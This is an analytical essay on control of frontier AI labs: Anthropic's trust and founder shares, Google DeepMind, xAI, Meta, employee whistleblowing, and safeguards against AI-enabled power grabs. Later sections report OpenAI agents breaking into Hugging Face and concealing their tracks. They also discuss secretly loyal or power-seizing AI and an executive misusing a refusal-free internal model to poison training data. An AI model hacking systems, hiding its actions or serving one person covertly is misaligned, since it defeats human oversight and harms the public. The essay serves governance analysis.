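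Public shareholders are in the weakest position. Anthropic says in its prospectus that their votes will generally not affect outcomes. If they want Anthropic to release a model that its safety staff consider too risky, they can propose it, but the founders can vote the proposal down. They also can't elect directors who agree with them, because the founders decide three seats and the trust decides four.

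If the founders can't reach a majority, however, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as Class A. For example, one founder might leave and the other six split three to three. If 60% of Class A votes then favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F votes do too, so the public investors decide the outcome.

Investors also have leverage that doesn't depend on votes. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its money in hand at $131 billion. Anthropic has to get the difference from customers or new investment, and both would be harder to secure if it kept its best model off the market.

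The trust looks weak against a risky release initiated by management, which is more likely than one initiated by shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit has a committee that can halt a release, but Anthropic's trustees have no such power. Before the launch, they would have to learn of the plan, persuade their directors to stop it, and replace any who refused. This could work for a decision that takes months, but if management launches within days of deciding, the trustees can do little except replace directors afterwards.

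### Can anyone overrule or abolish the trust?

Morley and colleagues described three ways to change the trust or its powers. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could do the same, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A supermajority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, a power the lawyers called a failsafe to protect stockholders' interests. The required supermajority was to rise as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and as its technology became more powerful.

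According to Longterm Wiki, an automatically checked reference site, the required supermajority before November 2025 was 75% of eligible voting power, though separate majorities of founders' and investors' shares would also have sufficed. The source is weak, and the 75% figure has since expired.

By October 2026 the override was no longer visible in the charter. The only relevant clause loops found there covered turning Class T into ordinary shares, and it required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. He inferred that any way around the trustees must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. The trust also seems to be a party to a separate voting agreement, which was not public either and could conceivably limit whom the trust may appoint. He thought Anthropic might publish both agreements as part of the listing.

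Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The employees' Class E shares, which vote on only a few matters and earn nothing, presumably exist at least partly for this purpose. In 2023 the lawyers presented this failsafe as a protection for stockholders in general. If Mowshowitz is right, the chief executive and his staff can now use it.

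A similar coalition defeated OpenAI's board, but Anthropic's employees would not need to threaten to resign, because they could vote with the founders. A vote would be less destructive, but it also means that trustees who oppose a popular chief executive must expect to lose legally as well as in practice.

The founders can't simply ignore the trust, though. They need the employees' support to overrule it, and asking for that support would make a private disagreement public. A vote to overrule Bernanke and the other trustees on safety would embarrass a company that promotes itself as safety-focused, and might alarm customers and governments. The trustees' greatest power may therefore be their ability to go public, which they would keep even if the charter were amended, unless they have agreed to stay silent.

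Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock disappears or passes to someone not bound by the company's mission. Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* This protection is weak because the law gives directors so much discretion in balancing that purpose against profit.

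### What do the trustees know?

Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain major actions. The examples in loops are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but not a veto. Neither example covers training a model or using it inside the company.

The trustees' agreement with Anthropic also lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse a request, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or when the effort would be clearly unreasonable and far greater than the benefit. These terms are generous on paper, but a right to request information helps most when the trustees already suspect something.

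Outside evaluators could make the trustees less dependent on management for information. Amodei has backed the idea of placing independent evaluators inside Anthropic and other labs. The nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research recently reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. Trustees can ask management about such a report without waiting to be briefed.

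There is no known case of the trust publicly opposing management. The trustees may have agreed with every important decision, changed some of them in private, or deferred to the founders. Outsiders can't tell which, because the trust does not have to file any public reports. The descriptions in Anthropic's own announcements also vary. Anthropic called the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when it announced Bernanke's appointment. In the announcement of his own appointment, Fontaine spoke of helping Anthropic's leadership "navigate critical decisions", which an adviser can do without ever refusing anything.

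The trustees could help outsiders judge the trust's power by reporting each year how often they met, what they asked for, whether Anthropic withheld anything, and whether they removed or declined to reappoint a director. None of this would reveal trade secrets. But if the trust never used its powers over many years, outsiders would still have trouble telling whether the trustees had influenced Anthropic through persuasion or had done little.

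### Does the design spread power or move it?

The seven founders and the trustees, about a dozen people in all, together choose every director of a company worth $1.75 trillion. Ordinary investors have lost most of the influence that shareholders usually have. This was done in the public's name, but the public has gained no vote.

In the prospectus, Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and admits that their decisions may reduce the value of the stock. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*, it also warns that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, and that the structure will make unwanted mergers and takeovers more difficult. These features are advantages if the alternative is that the highest bidder for the shares controls the models.

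But the people inside this circle are close to one another, and some of the usual protections are missing. Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board, and controlled companies don't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trust was supposed to be an independent check on insiders, but its power to elect most of the board legally allows an insider to help nominate directors.

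The design has mostly moved power from investors to a small group and divided some of it within that group. The trustees can block the founders on an ordinary charter amendment and can probably force out a chief executive. The founders can reverse this if the employees back them, so the employees, who far outnumber the founders and trustees combined, arguably have the deciding vote. They are not neutral, because many of them own stock that would lose value if the trustees stopped a profitable release.

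The balance of power will shift as the founders leave. The Class F share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, although The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* also mentions successors, who might make the share last longer. The board then divides into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover. The Class T share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once the Class F share is gone.

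That may be too late. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that some people working on AI think it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. If they are right, the most dangerous decisions will come while the founders still hold their 50.1%. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems are safe. But Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If Amodei broke his promise, the trustees would be the only people outside the company who could replace most of the directors for allowing it.

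## Who controls the other leading labs?

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in giving a foundation or a trust power over their boards. At Google DeepMind, Elon Musk's xAI and Meta, a parent company or a founder has the final say, as at many technology companies. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to negotiate a different arrangement.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, then a small London research company, in 2014. In 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, an online commentary, Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, had made it a condition of the sale that Google would not make this kind of agreement.

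A condition like that is useful only if someone is willing to enforce it. The sellers had the best claim, but those who stayed at DeepMind would have had to sue their own employer.

The founders wanted a stronger safeguard. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that they had proposed, among other ideas, a legal structure that nonprofit groups use, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over, and that an ethics board mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

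DeepMind's founders had little leverage to win independence from Google, which already owned the company and paid for its research. Their main threat was to leave. OpenAI's nonprofit kept its control in 2025 partly because two attorneys general had authority over a charity's assets, but DeepMind was an ordinary subsidiary, and no official had a similar reason to step in. Even if Google had agreed, an independent DeepMind would still have needed someone to pay for its computers, and OpenAI's experience with Microsoft suggests that this funder would have had considerable power over it.

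After 2021, DeepMind's autonomy depended on Google's consent and on Hassabis's standing inside the company. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he gave up that job in August 2026 to become chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs Google DeepMind and reports to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Hassabis still advises on models and research, according to The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*.

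*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several engineers feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy. Even if DeepMind has that autonomy now, the engineers have reason to worry, because Google can withdraw it whenever it likes.

Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, left at the same time to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He said the company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. By leaving, Dean got some of the freedom that DeepMind's founders had failed to negotiate, though Google has invested in the new company and provides its cloud services.

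### Who can stop a Gemini release?

A group called the Launch Review forum approves releases of Google DeepMind's models, including the Gemini family, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The forum can presumably also refuse a release. But it is part of Google DeepMind, whose head answers to Pichai, so a refusal probably lasts only as long as senior management accepts it.

Google's more senior councils only advise. The AGI Futures Council, a group of senior Google managers and Alphabet board members, makes recommendations on the long-term risks and benefits of AGI. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, recommends safety measures, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

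The company's written safety policy doesn't make the chain of command much clearer. The one-paragraph governance section of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) refers to "escalation procedures" but names no body that makes the final decision. The policy also lets an unnamed "appropriate governance function" approve small, low-risk releases to trusted testers without the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section thin and finds that the policy still relies on internal judgment.

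The policy also leaves a lot of discretion to whoever decides. If a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, for example, Google must judge that its safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model to outsiders, but not before using it internally or developing it further. Google may count the fact that rivals already offer something similar with few safeguards as a reason to find the risk acceptable.

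Google does hold models back. It initially limited Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google must have been under considerable pressure to ship, because an earlier model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release dates that year. But management made this choice itself. A launch that Pichai wanted and the forum refused would be a better test of the forum, and there is no public example of one.

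Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of Alphabet's votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so the board would find it difficult to act against their wishes.

### Google's nine-day ethics council

Google has also tried taking advice from outsiders. On March 26, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced a council of eight people to consider questions such as facial recognition and fairness. Its members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. The council was due to meet four times that year, starting in April.

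Two of the appointments drew immediate objections. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review* (2019), 2,476 Google employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her record on gay and transgender issues. Critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company, who had worked on US military projects. Google ended the council on April 4.

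The council could only have given advice, and Google chose its members and subject and closed it without needing anyone's permission. Its collapse is therefore weak evidence against outside bodies with real authority. But it suggests that such a body needs a selection process that people accept, since staff fought hard over seats even on a council that couldn't block anything.

### How Musk came to control xAI through SpaceX

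Musk launched xAI in March 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form similar to the one OpenAI and Anthropic use in Delaware. Nevada's version was stricter on paper. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that xAI needed an outsider to assess its effect on society and the environment every year, and had to publish a report.

xAI never published those reports, according to a summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion. By May 9, 2024, it had removed the public benefit language from its charter, as Sacra's *xAI Ends Public Benefit Status* recounts from Nevada records. Musk was suing OpenAI over its own turn towards profit at around the same time.

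Hardly anyone noticed the change. A year later, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the public benefit form, and Musk's lawyer still described it that way in court filings against OpenAI. An advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, eventually found the change in the state's records and accused xAI of using the status for publicity. Unlike OpenAI, xAI did not need an official's approval for the change. If even Musk's lawyer could miss it, the status had probably made little difference to how the company worked.

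Musk's SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so control of the lab now depends on SpaceX's shares and charter. SpaceX's Class A shares carry one vote and its Class B shares carry ten. When the company published its prospectus in May, before listing on Nasdaq, Musk held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). JBizNews' *Going Public, Staying in Command* (2026) reported that the sale of new shares was expected to reduce this to a little over 82%.

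Ten-vote shares let a founder keep control with a small part of the company. Suppose a founder owns a fraction x of all the shares, each with ten votes, and everyone else's shares have one vote. The founder has a majority when

10x > 1 − x

which means that x must be more than one-eleventh, or about 9%. A founder can therefore sell roughly nine-tenths of a company and still choose every director.

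SpaceX's charter protects Musk even further. *Reading SpaceX's S-1* (2026) quotes a clause under which only a majority of the Class B votes, counted separately, can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Even if public investors acquired most of the company's votes, they could not dismiss him while he kept most of the Class B shares.

Even at companies with two classes of shares, the board typically keeps the formal authority to remove the chief executive, according to the Reuters reporters Wang and Binnie. In an emergency, directors at such a company could dismiss a founder, as OpenAI's did, and the founder would have to replace them to get the job back. SpaceX's directors apparently can't dismiss Musk. Nasdaq's rules don't require most of them to be independent, because Musk controls the company. The charter also lets him run competing businesses, according to Fortune's *SpaceX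 finally files IPO prospectus* (2026), so he could in principle start another AI lab.

Musk has himself described why this might be dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that in 2024 he wanted about 25% of the votes at Tesla, his car company, and said this was not enough for him to control it "even if I go bonkers". SpaceX's shareholders do not have that protection against him.

Concentrated control makes it easier to act on a good decision. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, Musk replied that Amodei was right, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Musk could slow xAI's work immediately without persuading a board or a trust, but he could also speed it up again whenever he chose, and nobody at SpaceX could hold him to what he had said.

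### Zuckerberg's control of Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, has held a majority of the company's votes since it listed in 2012. He, too, holds his majority through shares that carry ten votes each. Meta's board has the formal power to dismiss him, but he can replace the directors.

Other shareholders can put proposals to a vote but can't win without him. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted them. It made a concession under outside pressure instead, agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reported.

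Meta has agreed to follow the decisions of one independent body, the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020 and hears appeals about posts on Meta's social networks. Meta must carry out the board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but the board's wider policy recommendations are only advice. The board can order Meta to restore a deleted photograph, for example, but it has no authority over whether Meta trains or releases an AI model, and it can't dismiss anyone.

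According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg opposes shared oversight of AI and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. This position has some merit because a company usually understands its products better than outsiders do, and common rules could spread one body's mistakes across the industry or help the biggest labs keep out competitors.

But company responsibility works only if the company pays for the harm it causes. The $18 billion settlement shows that this sometimes happens, but that it can take years after the first warnings. That delay would matter far more if the harm were irreversible. At Meta, leaving safety to the company means leaving it to Zuckerberg, because nobody inside can overrule him for long.

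### Chinese developers

China's leading developers include large listed companies such as Alibaba and private ones such as DeepSeek, which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls. Their ownership is broadly similar to that of American labs, but the state has more ways to influence them. In 2021, for instance, a state-backed fund bought 1% of an important Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and received one of its three board seats.

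Since 2023, China has also required companies to undergo a government security assessment before offering the public an AI service that could influence public opinion. Regulators can therefore block a chatbot's launch. But the rules emphasize political content and don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so they could fail to address some of the dangers that most worry safety researchers.

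Outsiders know less about these companies' own safety rules. A version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compiled before Google's April 2026 update lists twelve developers that had published policies for severe risks. The list includes Meta, xAI, South Korea's Naver and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but no Chinese company. Chinese labs may test for the same dangers in private, but the public can't check whether a lab follows a policy it hasn't published.

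### Comparing the labs

The table covers standing arrangements, so it leaves out ordinary shareholder lawsuits and one-off government orders, such as the one that briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models in June 2026.

| Lab | Who can dismiss the chief executive? | Who can block a release? | Can an outsider enforce either power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board, which the Foundation appoints | Management, or the Foundation's safety committee | Partly: California can sue if OpenAI breaks their agreement |
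| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | Management or the board | Partly: some stockholders can enforce the trust in court, but the public can't |
| Google DeepMind | Pichai can replace the unit's head; Alphabet's board can replace Pichai | The Launch Review forum, or senior management | No |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk, through his Class B shares | Musk, or managers who answer to him | No |
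| Meta | The board, whose members Zuckerberg can replace | Management, and ultimately Zuckerberg | No |
| DeepSeek | Liang, as controlling owner | Management, or regulators for public services in China | Regulators can enforce their own decisions on releases |

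## Can employees act as a check on management?

OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in November 2023, but their threat to leave helped restore Sam Altman as chief executive within days. They sided with him against the board, but in principle employees could use the same power against a chief executive. This would matter most at companies such as Meta and xAI, where hardly anyone else can overrule the chief executive.

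### Where the power comes from, and what weakens it

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rival labs are eager to hire them. A lab that loses its best researchers falls behind, and the competitor that hires them gains their experience. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues that this is partly why public criticism of labs works, since companies fear that their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys.

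Staff also know things that outsiders can't easily learn, such as what a model did in testing and which safety steps a team skipped. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that employees are among the few people who can hold labs to account while governments don't oversee them effectively.

But employees also have a financial reason not to challenge management. Equity often makes up most of a technology worker's pay, according to Business Insider. An employee with $2 million of stock loses $200,000 if a delayed release cuts the company's value by a tenth. A lone protester, much like Hart and Zingales's small shareholder, also makes a personal sacrifice with little chance of changing the outcome. A joint letter eases this problem because a company can't easily fire hundreds of people at once, but someone has to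 risk starting it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreement barred former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from admitting that the agreement existed, according to Vox reporting quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

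Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left in April 2024, refused anyway. He put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

That May, after Vox published the terms, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 with his signature, which made it harder to believe that he hadn't known.

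On May 23 OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its exit agreement. NBC Los Angeles reported that a spokesperson apologised and told CNBC that the old language "doesn't reflect our values". According to Quartz, OpenAI also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. People who had negotiated individual deals, and who may well have been senior, could therefore still be barred from criticising the company.

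In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees used their new freedom to criticize the company and filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. One of them, Todor Markov, accused Altman of lying directly to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices, Fortune (2025) reported. Under the old terms, a former employee who said this could have lost a large sum of money.

### The open letter of June 2024

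*A Right to Warn* appeared on June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI backed down. Of the thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Of the five who still worked at a lab, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name. The signatories asked labs for four things.

| Request | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| No ban on criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested equity | OpenAI had largely conceded this before the letter |
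| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly adopted: OpenAI has an internal hotline, and California now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel |
| A culture in which staff can raise concerns publicly while protecting trade secrets | OpenAI says it has one, but researchers it dismissed in 2026 dispute this |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed | No leading lab appears to have accepted this |

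OpenAI replied that staff could already raise concerns through the hotline, question-and-answer sessions with the board and talks with their managers, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024). It also said it had to protect its technology from malicious actors. This is a reasonable objection to the fourth request, because the same document can contain both evidence of danger and a design that a rival would want to copy. But the hotline doesn't satisfy the second request, because it belongs to the company that employees may want to report.

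### The resignations of 2026

Two researchers resigned publicly within about a week in February 2026, Scripps News reported. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationship troubles, and she thought an advertising business built on those conversations could lead OpenAI to manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to prevent. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, gave a vaguer reason. He wrote that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to ensure that an organisation's principles guided its actions.

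Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 attracted far more attention, with his post drawing more than 125 million views (Mint, *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). He had spent three years training base models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

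Coxon's evidence was narrower than his headline claim. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that he feared what pressure to win would do later. He had worked there for only four months, and his equity would have started to vest after six. He therefore had less to lose than a long-serving colleague with the same worries, but had also seen less of the company.

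In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for twelve major launches and led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic on October 3, blaming the company's culture, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*.

### Robinson's argument about safety culture

OpenAI's usual method is to release a system, find its problems and then strengthen the safeguards. Robinson thinks that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that they get worse as models improve. He wants labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes or reactors safe.

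OpenAI told reporters that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to, and that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators. But Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" in a reply that Mowshowitz quoted. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended gradual release as the way labs would discover that further scaling is too dangerous. Gradual release can do this safely only if the early failures are small enough to recover from.

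Mowshowitz agrees with Robinson about culture, because people determined to get around a safety rule will usually find a way. He also thinks methods from aviation would not be enough for systems smarter than their makers. Even a strong culture is also limited as a check on management, because managers decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss. Robinson said that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies.

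### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had campaigned to keep AI systems' written reasoning readable, so people could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

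The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On September 1 The Information published a story about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source. Investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the researchers had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on the app Signal.

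OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In a later statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it added that its investigation had found a breach beyond anything in the researchers' own account, but it did not say what the breach was.

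The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he sent him. Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he says "talking to METR was my job". Wang was told she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

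Wiblin suspects a pretext, because the three got weak and differing reasons in simultaneous meetings. But a genuine search for a leak could also turn up a different violation by each person. Labs have good reason to guard their designs, and Anthropic likewise tells staff not to share model architectures with METR. The public evidence doesn't establish OpenAI's motive. OpenAI could do the most to clarify it by describing the larger breach, though privacy or employment law may limit what it can say.

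The dismissals could discourage other staff even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the three dismissed researchers asked the company to state clearly how staff may work with such groups. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls this a key early test of whether OpenAI wants to repair the damage.

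### What do whistleblower laws protect?

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct. If a researcher finds that a new model hides its reasoning and management trains a bigger one anyway, she may have no legal violation to report.

California has partly closed this gap. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report activities they reasonably believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The act also protects these employees when they report violations of it. Large developers must let them report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on its response.

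The act also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This could matter in cases like that of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

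But the special protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon, who trained base models, would probably not have qualified, and Hitzig's worry about advertising was too far removed from mass casualties to be covered. The act protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people with the right authority inside the company, but not messages to journalists or outside evaluators. It would therefore have helped Balesni and Korbak only with the concerns they raised internally.

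A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and former staff as well, and would protect reports that a company failed to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

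### Which protests changed a company's behaviour?

The campaign against OpenAI's exit agreements is the clearest success. The demand was specific and easy to grant, journalists had the documents, and every employee with equity had a personal interest in the outcome. Google's staff had similar advantages in 2019, when their petition helped end an advisory council that the company could easily do without.

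Protests about priorities have been less successful. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His team was short of computing power even though OpenAI had promised it 20% of its supply, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI then closed the team. By that August, about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI safety staff remained, by Kokotajlo's count in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. The departures, which he described as people "individually giving up", left fewer employees to object to later decisions.

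Leike moved to Anthropic and continued his work there. Resignations can shift talent to a lab that departing employees consider more careful, which gives other labs a reason to improve. They can also add a competitor to the race, as happened when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have changed course because of Hitzig or Sharma. Coxon's warning had more effect, since Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research after he resigned. But METR had published its alarming report on the Hugging Face break-in only days earlier, which may also have influenced them, and a lab gives up nothing by endorsing the idea unless it then delays a model.

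Wang and 1,385 others had also signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that they made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, whereas OpenAI's staff had been nearly unanimous in 2023. Signing also did not commit them to leave if the labs carried on.

After dismissing the three researchers, OpenAI said it "strongly agreed" with their recommendations, which included keeping its promise to embed outside safety assessors. It also disclosed a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. OpenAI had made that promise before the dismissals, so the letter can at most have made it harder to drop.

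Employees' bargaining power may not last. AI already accounts for much of Anthropic's recent speed-up, which for now may make the people who direct the AI systems more valuable. But if a lab eventually needs only a few dozen researchers, management can choose them for loyalty and carry on when others quit. Staff who want lasting influence have reason to bargain for written rights soon, while a walkout would still hurt the lab.

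## What rules could spread control of advanced AI inside a lab?

A lab that can run with very few staff has very few people who might refuse an order. In 2025 the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that AI could remove the same check on anyone trying to seize power illegally, by replacing the soldiers, officials and engineers who might have refused to help. It then matters a great deal who can give the AI systems instructions, and knowing who a company's shareholders and directors are isn't enough to tell.

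### How could AI help a small group seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three main ways a few people could use AI to seize power, two of which involve AI systems loyal to one person. The loyalty can be open, as when a head of government replaces soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that follow his orders, including unlawful ones. It can also be secret, as when someone at a lab trains a model that appears to serve all its users but serves one person, and armies and ministries then adopt it. Because labs use their current models to build the next ones, a secret loyalty could pass to later models without anyone adding it again.

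The remaining route is exclusive access, which requires no tampering. A lab's leaders might be the only people able to use a model far more capable than any other. They could set huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, hacking or weapons design before outsiders knew what the model could do.

Exclusive access looks like the least likely route today. Sceptics can reply that a company has no army, and that exclusive access wouldn't last because several labs now have models of similar strength. However, a lab's lead could grow if AI speeds up its research. These objections also do little to rule out the open-loyalty route, since a head of government already has an army.

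Another objection is that the plan only works if an AI able to take over a country would then hand control to the person who asked it to. Anyone who tried this would have to give AI systems a lot of freedom and remove the people who might monitor them. If the systems had other aims, they could keep the power for themselves. The plan might well fail, but the attempt would still endanger everyone else.

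Nobody is known to have tried it, and most of the argument remains a forecast. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and at times tried to cover their tracks, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. No executive had ordered the attack, so it was not a coup, but it supports one part of the argument, that large numbers of agents can carry out a hostile operation together without human helpers.

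### An executive's secret request

Suppose a lab's board will vote in ten days on whether to dismiss the chief executive. He opens an internal version of the company's best model, which lacks the usual refusals so that researchers can test it for dangerous abilities. He asks it to search staff messages for anything that would embarrass the directors who oppose him, and to write training examples that would make the next model quietly favour his interests. He wants both requests kept secret.

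One safeguard would require several people to approve sensitive uses of the AI, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile. The approvers would come from departments with different bosses, such as security and safety research. If each of three approvers has a 20% chance of going along with an improper request, and they decide independently, the chance that all three agree is 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But that figure no longer holds if the chief executive can pick three loyal approvers or tell them he is running a safety test. The rule would probably stop him only if someone else chose the approvers and they could see what he typed.

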